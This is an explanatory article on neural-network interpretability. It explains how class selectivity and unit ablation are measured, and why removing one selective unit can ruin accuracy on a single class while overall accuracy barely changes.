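# Why removing a single unit can disable one class or behaviour when selective units seem not to matter overall

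## What is a selective unit, and what does it mean to remove one?

An artificial neural network that recognises images is made of many small computing elements, called units, whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Units that respond strongly to one kind of thing, such as beds or butterflies, are called selective. To find out what a unit does, researchers often remove it by switching it off and see what the network then gets wrong. Two results from such experiments seem to conflict. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a single bed-detecting unit from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and its accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that across a whole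 network, a unit's selectivity hardly predicts how much its removal matters.

Much depends on what "selective", "remove" and "matter" mean, and the studies do not always mean the same thing by them.

### From an image to an answer

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. In a convolutional network, the kind usually used for images in this research, a unit is a small filter that slides across the grid. At each position, the unit multiplies the numbers under the filter by a set of weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Most of these networks then replace any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation at that position, and the grid of activations from all positions is its feature map. The feature map shows how strongly the filter's pattern is present and roughly where.

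Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the feature maps of the layer before. For example, in AlexNet, an early network that appears in many of these experiments, the first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, and the fifth has 256 (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). The later layers are fully connected, and a unit in them is a single neuron with one activation for the whole image. Morcos and colleagues use "unit" for both a single neuron and an entire feature map, and most later work follows them.

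A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a set of classes. Its last layer has one output per class, called a class score or logit, so an AlexNet trained on 1,000 kinds of object has 1,000 outputs. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. If the scores are 4.1 for bedroom, 3.8 for hotel room and 0.5 for kitchen, the answer is bedroom, by a narrow margin.

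### Selectivity for a class

The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience, compares a unit's favourite class with all the others. For a convolutional unit, they first average the activations over the feature map, which gives one number per image. They then average over the test images of each class and compute

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

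where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over the other classes. A unit with mean activation 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Had the rest been 0, the score would be 1, and had the rest also been 3, it would be 0. The range from 0 to 1 depends on activations never being negative, which the zeroing step guarantees.

The selectivity index depends only on the ratio of the two means. A unit with means of 0.03 and 0.01 scores 0.5, the same as a unit with means of 3 and 1, although its signal is a hundred times weaker. The index also leaves out the weights that connect the unit to later layers, so it doesn't measure how much the rest of the network uses the unit.

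Morcos and colleagues note that the index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. Suppose a unit's mean responses to ten classes rise in steps of 0.01 from 1.00 to 1.09. The highest mean is 1.09, the other nine average 1.04, and the index is 0.05/2.13, or about 0.02. Yet if the unit's response barely varies within a class, its activation is enough to tell all ten classes apart. To cover such cases, the team repeated its experiments with mutual information, which also measures information about several classes at once, and got similar results.

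A high score can also mislead. If a unit in a 365-class network fires at 3 for forty classes and at 0 for the remaining 325, the index compares its response to one of the forty with its mean over the 364 other classes. That mean is only about 0.32, because most of those classes are silent, so the index is about 0.81. The unit therefore counts as highly selective for one class, although it cannot separate that class from thirty-nine others.

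A unit's average activations also don't show how it responds to individual images. Gale and colleagues examined an AlexNet unit with an index of about 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. But its activation was exactly zero on 72 of the 1,241 monarch images, or 5.8%. The team had recorded only images that AlexNet classified correctly, so the network recognised those 72 monarchs without any activity from this unit. More than 99% of the images that activated the unit above the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else were not monarchs, partly because monarchs are rare among the roughly 720,000 images. Gale and colleagues conclude that none of the hidden units they examined should be called an "object detector", though they grant that what counts as one is a matter of terminology.

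### Selectivity for a visual concept

A network that classifies places has no class for beds, so testing whether one of its units responds to beds requires a measure that does not depend on the network's own classes. The usual method is network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). It uses Broden, a set of images in which people have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts occurs. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes.

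The procedure for one unit runs as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and collect the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare that region with the region labelled as the concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. If the unit's region covers 100 pixels, the bed covers 300 and they share 80, the union is 320 and the IoU is 80/320 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues sum intersections and unions over the whole dataset before dividing. They label the unit with its best-matching concept and count it as a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

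*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls that cut-off surprisingly low and notes that it comes without explanation. Two regions of equal size would pass if about 8% of each overlapped the other. Bau and colleagues had already said that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged. This supports their comparisons between networks but gives less support to the label on any one unit.

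However, scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. The method marks only 0.5% of positions, so for a concept that fills 10% of the pixels, even a perfectly placed region could reach an IoU of only about 0.05. A unit with a modest score can also be a decent detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a later version of the method, with a top-1% threshold and a separate segmentation network in place of human labels. In a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene, and never on the label "airplane", they found a unit that matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.090. A threshold on that unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

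The labels are approximate. When Bau and colleagues asked people in 2017 whether a label described most of a unit's top image patches, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's fifth layer but 37% in its first. For descriptions written by humans, the figures were 91% and 82%. A unit will also look unselective if it responds consistently to a pattern that isn't in the reference set.

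### Removing a unit and counting the damage

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation at a constant, so that it no longer depends on the input. For a convolutional unit, this means fixing the whole feature map. Morcos and colleagues set the activation to zero, after finding that fixing it at the unit's average harmed the network more. Zhou and colleagues set the unit's weights and bias to zero, which also makes its activation zero for every image. Neither team retrained the network afterwards, so the later layers kept the weights they had learned with the unit intact.

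The effect of removing a unit is easiest to follow when the unit feeds directly into the class scores. In the earlier image, bedroom scored 4.1 and hotel room 3.8. If one unit has activation 2, with a weight of 0.4 towards bedroom and 0.1 towards hotel room, it contributes 0.8 to the first score and 0.2 to the second. Without it the scores are 3.3 and 3.6, and the answer changes to hotel room. If bedroom had started at 6.0, it would have dropped to 5.2 and still won. Ablation affects accuracy only when it changes which class scores highest, so a unit can contribute to thousands of correct answers and removing it can still leave accuracy unchanged. On an image where the unit's activation was already zero, as with those 72 butterflies, ablating it to zero changes nothing.

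Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly. A class accuracy drop is how much accuracy on one class's images falls after an ablation, and Zhou and colleagues compute it for every class. The largest of these drops is the unit's maximum class accuracy drop. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. With ten such classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and doesn't change it on the others, overall accuracy falls by 2 points.

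Accuracy figures for a single class are not always comparable between studies. Zhou and colleagues count an image as correct when the right class scores higher than the other 364. Bau and colleagues, in their 2020 work, test whether the network can tell one class from everything else, on a balanced set where chance is 50%. A fall to 50% on that test means the network can no longer distinguish the class at all, but 50% is a respectable score when there are 365 classes to choose from.

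### Four questions that are easy to confuse

With these definitions, "does this unit matter for beds?" splits into four questions:

- Does the unit respond to beds?
- Does this network use the unit to recognise beds, or places that contain them?
- Does the network as a whole depend on the unit?
- Must any good network have units like it?

The selectivity index and network dissection both assess whether a unit responds to beds by observing it, without intervening. The unit might respond to beds only because they tend to appear with something else, or later layers might not use its output.

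*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) shows that the neurons that respond selectively to a kind of noise may not be the ones to repair when that noise degrades a model's output. The model studied reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, which suffer from a grainy noise called speckle. Resetting the 36 speckle-selective neurons to their values on a clean image made the reconstruction slightly worse. Resetting 64 other neurons in an early layer recovered 44.1% of the lost quality, and 96.5% of that gain remained when the speckle-selective neurons were kept at their noisy values. The experiment repaired activations instead of deleting them, so it does not show that the speckle-selective neurons are useless.

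To test whether the network uses a unit to recognise beds, we need to intervene on the unit and measure the effect on images that contain beds. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain that a strong version of the claim would predict that ablating units selective for a feature lowers accuracy on images containing that feature, in proportion to how selective the units are. The test also needs a control, since removing any units might do some harm. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) applies this design to a general-purpose audio model by comparing the effects of ablating class-specific neurons and randomly chosen ones. On recordings of emotional speech, ablating the class-specific neurons lowered accuracy for anger and happiness, with only minor changes elsewhere. On music, silencing neurons shared by classical and jazz improved the recognition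 of country and pop, which shows that the network used those neurons even though they led to errors on some inputs.

Overall accuracy, or a similar total over all classes, measures how much the whole network depends on a unit. Measuring accuracy for each class instead can change the result, even for the same units. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports little relationship between a unit's selectivity and the overall effect of ablating it, but a weak, statistically significant correlation (magnitude about 0.22) between selectivity and the largest accuracy drop in any single class.

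Ablation cannot show whether a network must have selective units to perform well. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain that removing a unit tests only a network that was trained with that unit present. A large drop in performance may mean that the other units never had to learn the removed unit's function. A small drop may mean that several units perform the same function, in which case selectivity could be essential even though no single selective unit is. Testing whether selectivity is needed requires training networks that are discouraged from developing it and measuring how well they perform.

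The effect of suppressing selectivity also depends on timing. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing it from the start of training hurt the network, while suppressing it later had little effect on final accuracy.

There is also a mathematical reason to treat performance and selectivity as separate properties. In a 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of those units. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Because the mixing is reversible, the next layer can undo it exactly, so the network gives the same answer to every image as before. A network with far fewer concept detectors can therefore be just as accurate, although this one was made by altering a trained network, and training might never produce one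 like it.

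## What did the studies that found selectivity unimportant measure?

The finding that selective units matter no more than others comes mainly from Morcos and colleagues, who were originally studying how networks that learn a general rule differ from networks that memorise their examples. Large networks can memorise a training set even when its labels are random, yet similar networks often do well on images they have never seen. The team found that memorising networks depend more on individual units, and this led to the result about selectivity.

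### Networks that memorise break sooner

Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity than learning a rule. If so, a memorising network relies on more of its units, and damaging a randomly chosen unit is more likely to reduce its performance.

To test this, they trained three kinds of network:

- a small fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits
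- an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes
- a 50-layer residual network (ResNet) on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object

For some of the networks, they shuffled a fraction of the labels, so the networks could only get those images right by memorising them. They then ablated more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks with true labels, although how soon it fell did not always match the fraction shuffled. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also added random noise to all the units at once, and the networks with shuffled labels again did worse.

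Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so the team also trained 200 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. These differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. In another 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914.

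These experiments removed units in random order, so they did not take selectivity into account. Selectivity came up through batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread. Networks trained with it were more robust to ablation, and their feature maps were much less class-selective but carried more mutual information about the classes. Because the technique helped networks while making their units less selective, these results raised the question of whether selective units are useful.

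### One unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues then ablated each unit on its own and compared the damage, measured as the rise in test loss, with the unit's selectivity index. The loss on one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

Loss can change when accuracy doesn't. In the earlier case, removing a unit lowers the score for bedroom from 6.0 to 5.2 and for hotel room from 3.8 to 3.6. Bedroom still has the highest score, so accuracy doesn't change. But if kitchen, at 0.5, is the only other class, the probability of bedroom falls from about 0.90 to 0.83, and the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.19. The team averaged the loss over the test set, so each unit received one number for all classes together.

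They compared selectivity with the damage from removal using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if removing the more selective of any two units always does more damage, −1 if it always does less, and near 0 if there is no consistent relationship. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

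The CIFAR-10 figure pools units from all layers. Ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones, and selectivity rose with depth, so pooling would give a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the team calculated the correlation within each layer, the early layers still showed a negative relationship and the later layers showed none.

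Ranadive and colleagues, including Morcos, returned to the question in 2023 with ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They removed channels progressively, starting with the most selective, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing channels in random order. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle parts of the network, but removing the selective channels first did more damage in the last of the four modules. So the 2018 result holds up well for most of the network, but not for the part nearest the output. The two experiments differ slightly, since the 2023 one removed many selective channels together and the 2018 one removed a single unit at a time.

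When Morcos and colleagues used mutual information instead of the selectivity index, it was also a poor predictor of damage overall. The results were a little less consistent, though, because mutual information seemed somewhat related to damage in the very earliest and very latest layers in CIFAR-10.

They also compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights. Engineers who shrink networks use this sum to predict which units they can safely delete, so if selectivity also predicted importance, the two should rise together. They were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

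That check is reliable only to the extent that a weight's size indicates its importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights by size and by the accuracy lost when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings. Their study examined single connections, while Morcos and colleagues added up all the weights of a filter, so the finding does not overturn the check, but the direct ablations are still better evidence.

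### From "poor predictor" to "may be harmful"

Morcos and colleagues went beyond the correlations in their discussion, suggesting that highly class-selective units may harm a network's performance. They added that methods for understanding networks through such units, or through artificial images designed to activate a single unit as strongly as possible, "may be misleading".

The evidence that selectivity is harmful was indirect. Batch normalisation lowers selectivity and helps networks, but it also changes other things about training, so the benefit may not come from lower selectivity. The negative correlation shows only that removing selective units does less damage than removing other units. If selective units were harmful, removing them would have to lower the loss. The paper says that further work would have to establish whether selectivity helps or hurts.

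Morcos and Barrett (2018) put the claim more bluntly for a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. They wrote that "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats, are no more important than "confusing" neurons that respond to a seemingly random mix of things. The experiments measured importance by performance on all the classes together, so they did not test whether a network can lose its cat neurons and still recognise cats, though a reader could easily take the claim to mean that it can. Within months, Zhou and colleagues replied that the claims had opened a debate about whether individual units are worth studying at all.

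The warning about misleading methods has some independent support. In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos describe an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random static. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input may arrive at a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it in practice. This is a reason to doubt some descriptions of what a unit responds to, but it isn't evidence of how much the network depends on the unit.

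### What the experiments left open

Morcos and colleagues said they had examined selectivity for classes but not for features, and that their results might not apply to features. There was already some evidence that feature selectivity might matter, since Bau and colleagues had found in 2017 that networks with more concept-selective units did better on a dataset of human actions. Morcos and colleagues replied that those networks also differed in depth and total number of units, which could explain the link.

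Later work on features has given mixed results. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that ablating units strongly selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. Singh and Krishna found the opposite for units selective for speckle in radar images. They chose neurons to repair in the deeper layers either by selectivity for speckle or by an estimate of how much repairing each neuron would improve the reconstruction. With equal numbers of neurons, repairing those chosen by the estimate recovered 18.8% of the lost quality, while repairing those chosen by selectivity made quality slightly worse (−3.1%). The two findings are compatible because a classifier needs edges to recognise objects, while speckle hides what the model is trying to reconstruct.

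The other gap is that these studies measured damage as a total over classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a network for handwritten digits that had only 20 units in its first hidden layer and classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing one unit mainly affected the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. Removing another lowered it by 44.5 points, because accuracy fell by more than 80 points on most of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Meyes and colleagues took this to agree with Morcos and colleagues, since the unit that was easy to interpret was not especially important overall. But removing a unit that serves only one of ten digits can lower overall accuracy by about ten points at most, and with 1,000 classes the limit is a tenth of a point.

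*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, written later in 2018 and sharing two of its three authors with the earlier paper, states that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many others were unimportant.

The strength of a unit's activity, which the selectivity index ignores, may matter too. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units in each layer of four ImageNet networks into 16 equal groups by two properties: how much more active a unit was for a given class than for others, and how active it was on average. They ablated one group at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. In all four networks, the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average, while other highly selective groups often did little damage.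 Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak relationship because they had averaged over strongly and weakly active units. But they measured damage to one class at a time, so they did not show that selectivity would predict total loss once activity was taken into account.

### Deleting object-selective units

*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) is often cited as a replication of the 2018 result. Kanda and colleagues studied AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper network of a similar kind, both trained on ImageNet. They deleted each of the 4,096 units in two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, one at a time, and measured the percentage change in loss over 5,000 images. Their selectivity index has the same form as that of Morcos and colleagues.

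In both layers of both networks, the more selective units again tended to matter less, though in fc7 the relationship was very weak.

| Study | Network and units | Correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | 11-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | −0.428 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc6 | −0.43 |
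| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc7 | −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc6 | −0.32 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc7 | −0.10 |

Morcos and colleagues found the negative relationship mainly in early layers, but Kanda and colleagues found it in nearly every layer, and clearly in fc6, which is close to the output. They suggest that differences in the networks or their training may explain the discrepancy.

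The paper's title also says that deleting selective units "improves classification performance". The improvement is real but tiny. In the team's example, deleting a unit with a selectivity of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051%. The test images were the five that the network handled best in each category, so the loss was already low. Deletion lowered the loss for only 597 (roughly 29%) of the about 2,048 units in AlexNet's fc6 that were more selective than the median.

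The units that Kanda and colleagues call non-selective are also quite selective by ordinary standards. Their example unit has an index of 0.71, so it responds almost six times as strongly to its top category as to the average of the others. The median index in fc6 was 0.90, a ratio of 19. Some of this may be luck, because each category's average comes from only five images and the highest of 1,000 such averages will tend to be too high. Kanda and colleagues say that "relatively non-selective" might be a better name.

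Kanda and colleagues then examined the 597 units and found that deleting one typically raised the loss on the unit's own category and lowered it on the others. The reductions were small, but across the 999 other categories they added up to more than the increase. When the team deleted many units at once, the networks that did best kept a mixture of selective and less selective units.

Selective units can still be useful when the correlation between selectivity and damage is low. A low correlation means that removing the more selective of two units doesn't reliably do more damage, but removing either may do some. In AlexNet's fc7 layer, for example, half of the units had a selectivity index above 0.91, and selectivity barely predicted the damage, with a correlation of −0.09. Yet deleting the median unit raised the total loss by 0.064%, so most units in this highly selective layer helped the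 network slightly.

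## How can losing one unit ruin a class and barely change overall accuracy?

Morcos et al. and Kanda et al. measured damage as a total over all classes. In 2018 Zhou et al. ran similar ablations but also recorded the accuracy on each class. Removing the bed unit lowered their place-recognition network's accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4%. Most of this contrast arises because overall accuracy is averaged over many classes, so a large drop in a few of them barely changes it.

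### One class in an average of hundreds

If each of K classes has n test images, a class accuracy drop of d_k means n × d_k fewer correct answers. Adding these up and dividing by all K × n images gives the mean of the class drops:

overall drop = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_K) / K.

When overall accuracy is the average over K classes, a drop in one class lowers it by only 1/K of that drop. Even losing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes completely lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The place network has 365 classes, so drops of 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms lower its overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.10 points.

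The reported overall drop was 0.2 points, which adds up to about 73 points across the 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these, so other classes probably lost accuracy too. The estimate is rough because the published accuracies have only one decimal place, and the true sum could be anywhere from about 37 to 110 points.

The test sets for ImageNet and Places, the collection of scene photographs used to train the place network, have the same number of images in every class. When classes differ in size, each counts toward overall accuracy in proportion to its share of the images, so a network can lose the ability to recognise a rare class with even less effect on overall accuracy.

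Like accuracy, the loss that Morcos and colleagues used is an average over images, but it has no upper limit, so a severe enough failure on one class could raise it noticeably while barely changing accuracy. Averaging still makes the effect much smaller. If the probability of the right answer fell from 0.5 to 0.01 on every image of one class, the loss on those images would rise by about 3.9, but the average over 1,000 classes would rise by only about 0.004.

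### How other classes can gain

Removing a unit can also improve accuracy on some classes. A unit that raises the score for bedroom does so on any image that activates it, including photographs of hotel rooms. For example, a network might score a hotel room with a large bed at 3.9 for bedroom and 3.5 for hotel room, and so wrongly classify it as a bedroom. If the bed unit contributes 0.8 to the bedroom score and 0.2 to the hotel room score, removing it lowers them to 3.1 and 3.3, and the classification becomes correct.

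When removing the unit makes the network mislabel a bedroom as a hotel room, accuracy on bedrooms falls, but accuracy on hotel rooms stays the same because it counts only images of hotel rooms. Accuracy on a class rises only when the removal corrects images of that class that the intact network got wrong.

Suppose a network has ten classes of 100 test images each and classifies 80 correctly in each class, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Removing a unit cuts one class from 80 correct to 50, but the network now correctly classifies 12 images from other classes that it had got wrong. The total goes from 800 to 800 − 30 + 12 = 782, so overall accuracy falls by 1.8 points. Without the 12 recovered images, it would have fallen by 3 points. At least 42 images changed between right and wrong, more than twice the net loss of 18.

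Several experiments have found that removing units can improve performance on some classes. In the small digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. They suggest that training had given up a few digits to get many more right. In the audio model of *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, silencing the 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz improved performance on country and pop, while silencing 26 random neurons changed nothing. Kanda and colleagues found that removing a unit from either AlexNet or VGG-19 helped other categories at the expense of the unit's own.

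In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, removing a unit slightly improved accuracy on a few classes that had no obvious connection with it. If these gains came from correcting confusions, the classes that improved should resemble the ones that got worse, as hotel rooms resemble bedrooms. Some of the gains may therefore be due to chance.

Later papers treat the gains in other classes as more important. Leavitt and Morcos describe a "compensatory increase" that can often leave overall accuracy unaffected, and Ranadive and colleagues describe a "corresponding increase". But removing the bed unit did lower overall accuracy, and the drop would have been small even if no class had gained anything, because it was averaged over 365 classes.

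Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressing a language model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, can leave its accuracy nearly unchanged even when many answers change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed and original models in 1,707 cases. In 145 of them, accuracy was exactly equal, yet a median of 7.2% of answers had changed between right and wrong. These figures show how many answers can change without affecting overall accuracy, but compression alters weights throughout a model, so they don't measure the effect of removing one unit.

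### What happened across whole layers

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on both ImageNet and Places. They removed units one at a time and measured the effect using validation images, which the networks had not seen in training.

The classes that lost the most accuracy were usually related to what the unit responded to. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and accuracy also fell for fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except that they often carry printed lettering. So a unit that responds to a visual concept can matter to several classes without being a detector for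 any of them.

The waterfall unit was the most extreme case in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, but large drops were common. For more than half of the layer's units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. In the three layers for which the paper plots results, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, which agrees with the small overall effects in earlier work.

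The team also removed several units for each target class, one after another, each time choosing the remaining unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The intact network's accuracy averaged 50.6%, so after ten removals it recognised about a tenth of the target class's images. Removing the same number of units at random had a negligible effect.

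This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. At each step, the search picks the unit whose removal does the most harm, out of up to 256, and some removals will look harmful partly because of the particular images used. Random removal involves no such selection. A stricter test would choose the units on one set of images and measure the damage on another. Even so, the result suggests that recognition of a typical class depends heavily on a small part of the layer. It doesn't show whether that part consists of the units most selective for the class, which Bau and colleagues later examined for the ski resort class.

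### Less damage overall, more damage to one class

Zhou and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare each unit's selectivity with the damage its removal did to overall accuracy and to the worst-affected class. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found in other networks, but tended to damage the worst-affected class more.

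The paper's correlations treat drops in accuracy as negative numbers, so a loss of 50 points is −50. Selectivity's positive correlation with the overall accuracy drop therefore means that removing a more selective unit tends to do less damage to overall accuracy. Its negative correlation with the maximum class accuracy drop means that removing it tends to do more damage to the worst-affected class. The paper's explanation of its results confirms this reading.

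Both correlations can hold at once because selectivity affects how the damage is distributed. Imagine that removing a highly selective unit costs one class 30 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing an unselective unit costs every class 0.3 points:

| Removed unit | Drop in the worst-hit class | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 30 points | 0.08 points |
| Unselective | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

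Removing the unselective unit lowers overall accuracy almost four times as much as removing the selective unit, but removing the selective unit does a hundred times as much damage to its worst-hit class.

Part of this pattern follows from the definition of selectivity. Removing a unit with an index of exactly 1 can affect only one class, so in a network with 365 classes it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, even if accuracy on that class falls to zero. Removing an unselective unit has no such limit. Real units rarely reach an index of 1, so the limit is only approximate for them, but a test based on overall accuracy is still likely to rank selective units as unimportant.

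Zhou and colleagues found the same reversal for the correlation between a unit's activation and the probability that the network assigns to a class, and for how well a unit matched a visual concept, measured by intersection over union. The match with a concept was less closely related than selectivity to the damage in the worst-hit class. They attribute this to concept units contributing to many classes, as a bed unit does to youth hostels, bedrooms and hotel rooms.

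By contrast, removing units with a larger sum of absolute weights tended to do more damage on both measures. The size of individual weights is a less reliable guide, according to Chen and colleagues. When they disturbed the largest tenth of a network's weights, accuracy fell by 45–80% under some kinds of disturbance, compared with 3–7% for random weights. But about a third of these large weights had almost no effect.

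### How much of the worst drop is chance?

The maximum class accuracy drop can be too high because, with hundreds of classes, one is likely to have several more images misclassified by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied a similar problem in measures of how unequally a model performs for different groups of people. They found that measures based on the best or worst group are too high on average, even if the model performs equally well for every group. In simulations with 5,000 people, the error grew as they divided them into more and smaller groups.

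With 50 test images per class, as in the ImageNet experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a 10-point drop in a class's accuracy is only five images. Suppose removing a unit does no harm on balance, but in every class a random 2% of the images change from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. On average, each class loses one correct image and gains one. The chance that a particular class loses at least five more than it gains is about 0.15%. But with 1,000 classes, the chance that at least one does is roughly three in four.

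The result for more than half of the units comes from the Places dataset, where the number of images per class is unclear. Zhou and colleagues report using 200. *Places* (2016), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives 50 validation images per class for the standard version with 365 classes. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, also gives 50 in its description but lists 36,500 validation images in total, which is 100 per class. Zhou and colleagues may have divided the dataset differently, since they also report 1.6 million training images, while the standard version has 1.8 million.

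The table shows the share of units whose removal would, by chance alone, lower accuracy on at least one of 365 classes by more than 10 points, if removing a unit corrected as many answers as it spoiled, at random.

| Test images per class | 4% of answers change | 10% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 8% | over 90% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | about 20% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | about 0.1% |

With 200 images per class, chance cannot plausibly explain drops of this size in more than half of the units. With 50, it could if removing a single unit switched 10% of the answers between right and wrong, but the paper does not report that rate. Ten per cent would be surprisingly high for one unit out of 256, since the median in Singh's comparisons was 12% for compressing a whole model. Chance alone would not produce a 50-point drop like the one on waterfalls at any of these sample sizes.

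Small samples also make it hard to show that a class was unharmed. Singh gives a formula for the number of test items needed to show that two versions of a model have the same accuracy to within a chosen margin, which depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. If 4% change, it takes about 620 images of a class to show that removing a unit changed accuracy on that class by no more than 2 points, but only 25 to show that it changed by no more than 10. At that rate, 50 images per class are enough to rule out a large loss in a particular class, but not a small loss or gain.

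#### Comparing units with random directions

Zhou and colleagues included a control that addresses part of this problem. They used it to test whether removing a unit hurts some class more than removing any equally large piece of the layer's information would. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units, then set one coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. The rotation is reversible and does no harm itself, so any damage comes from removing the mixture.

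In the fifth layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18, removing a real unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random mixture of units. The team took the maximum over the same classes in both cases, so luck should raise both results. The greater damage from removing real units is therefore good evidence that they are more specialised than arbitrary mixtures.

The control isn't perfect, because the chance variation in a class's accuracy depends on how many answers change. Removing real units lowered overall accuracy slightly more than removing random mixtures did, so it may also have changed more answers. But doubling the number of changed answers increases the chance variation by only about 40%. This could explain part of a modest gap between units and mixtures, but it is unlikely to explain the largest drops. The comparison also covers the layer as a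 whole, so it can't identify which of the many units with drops just over 10 points really matter to a class.

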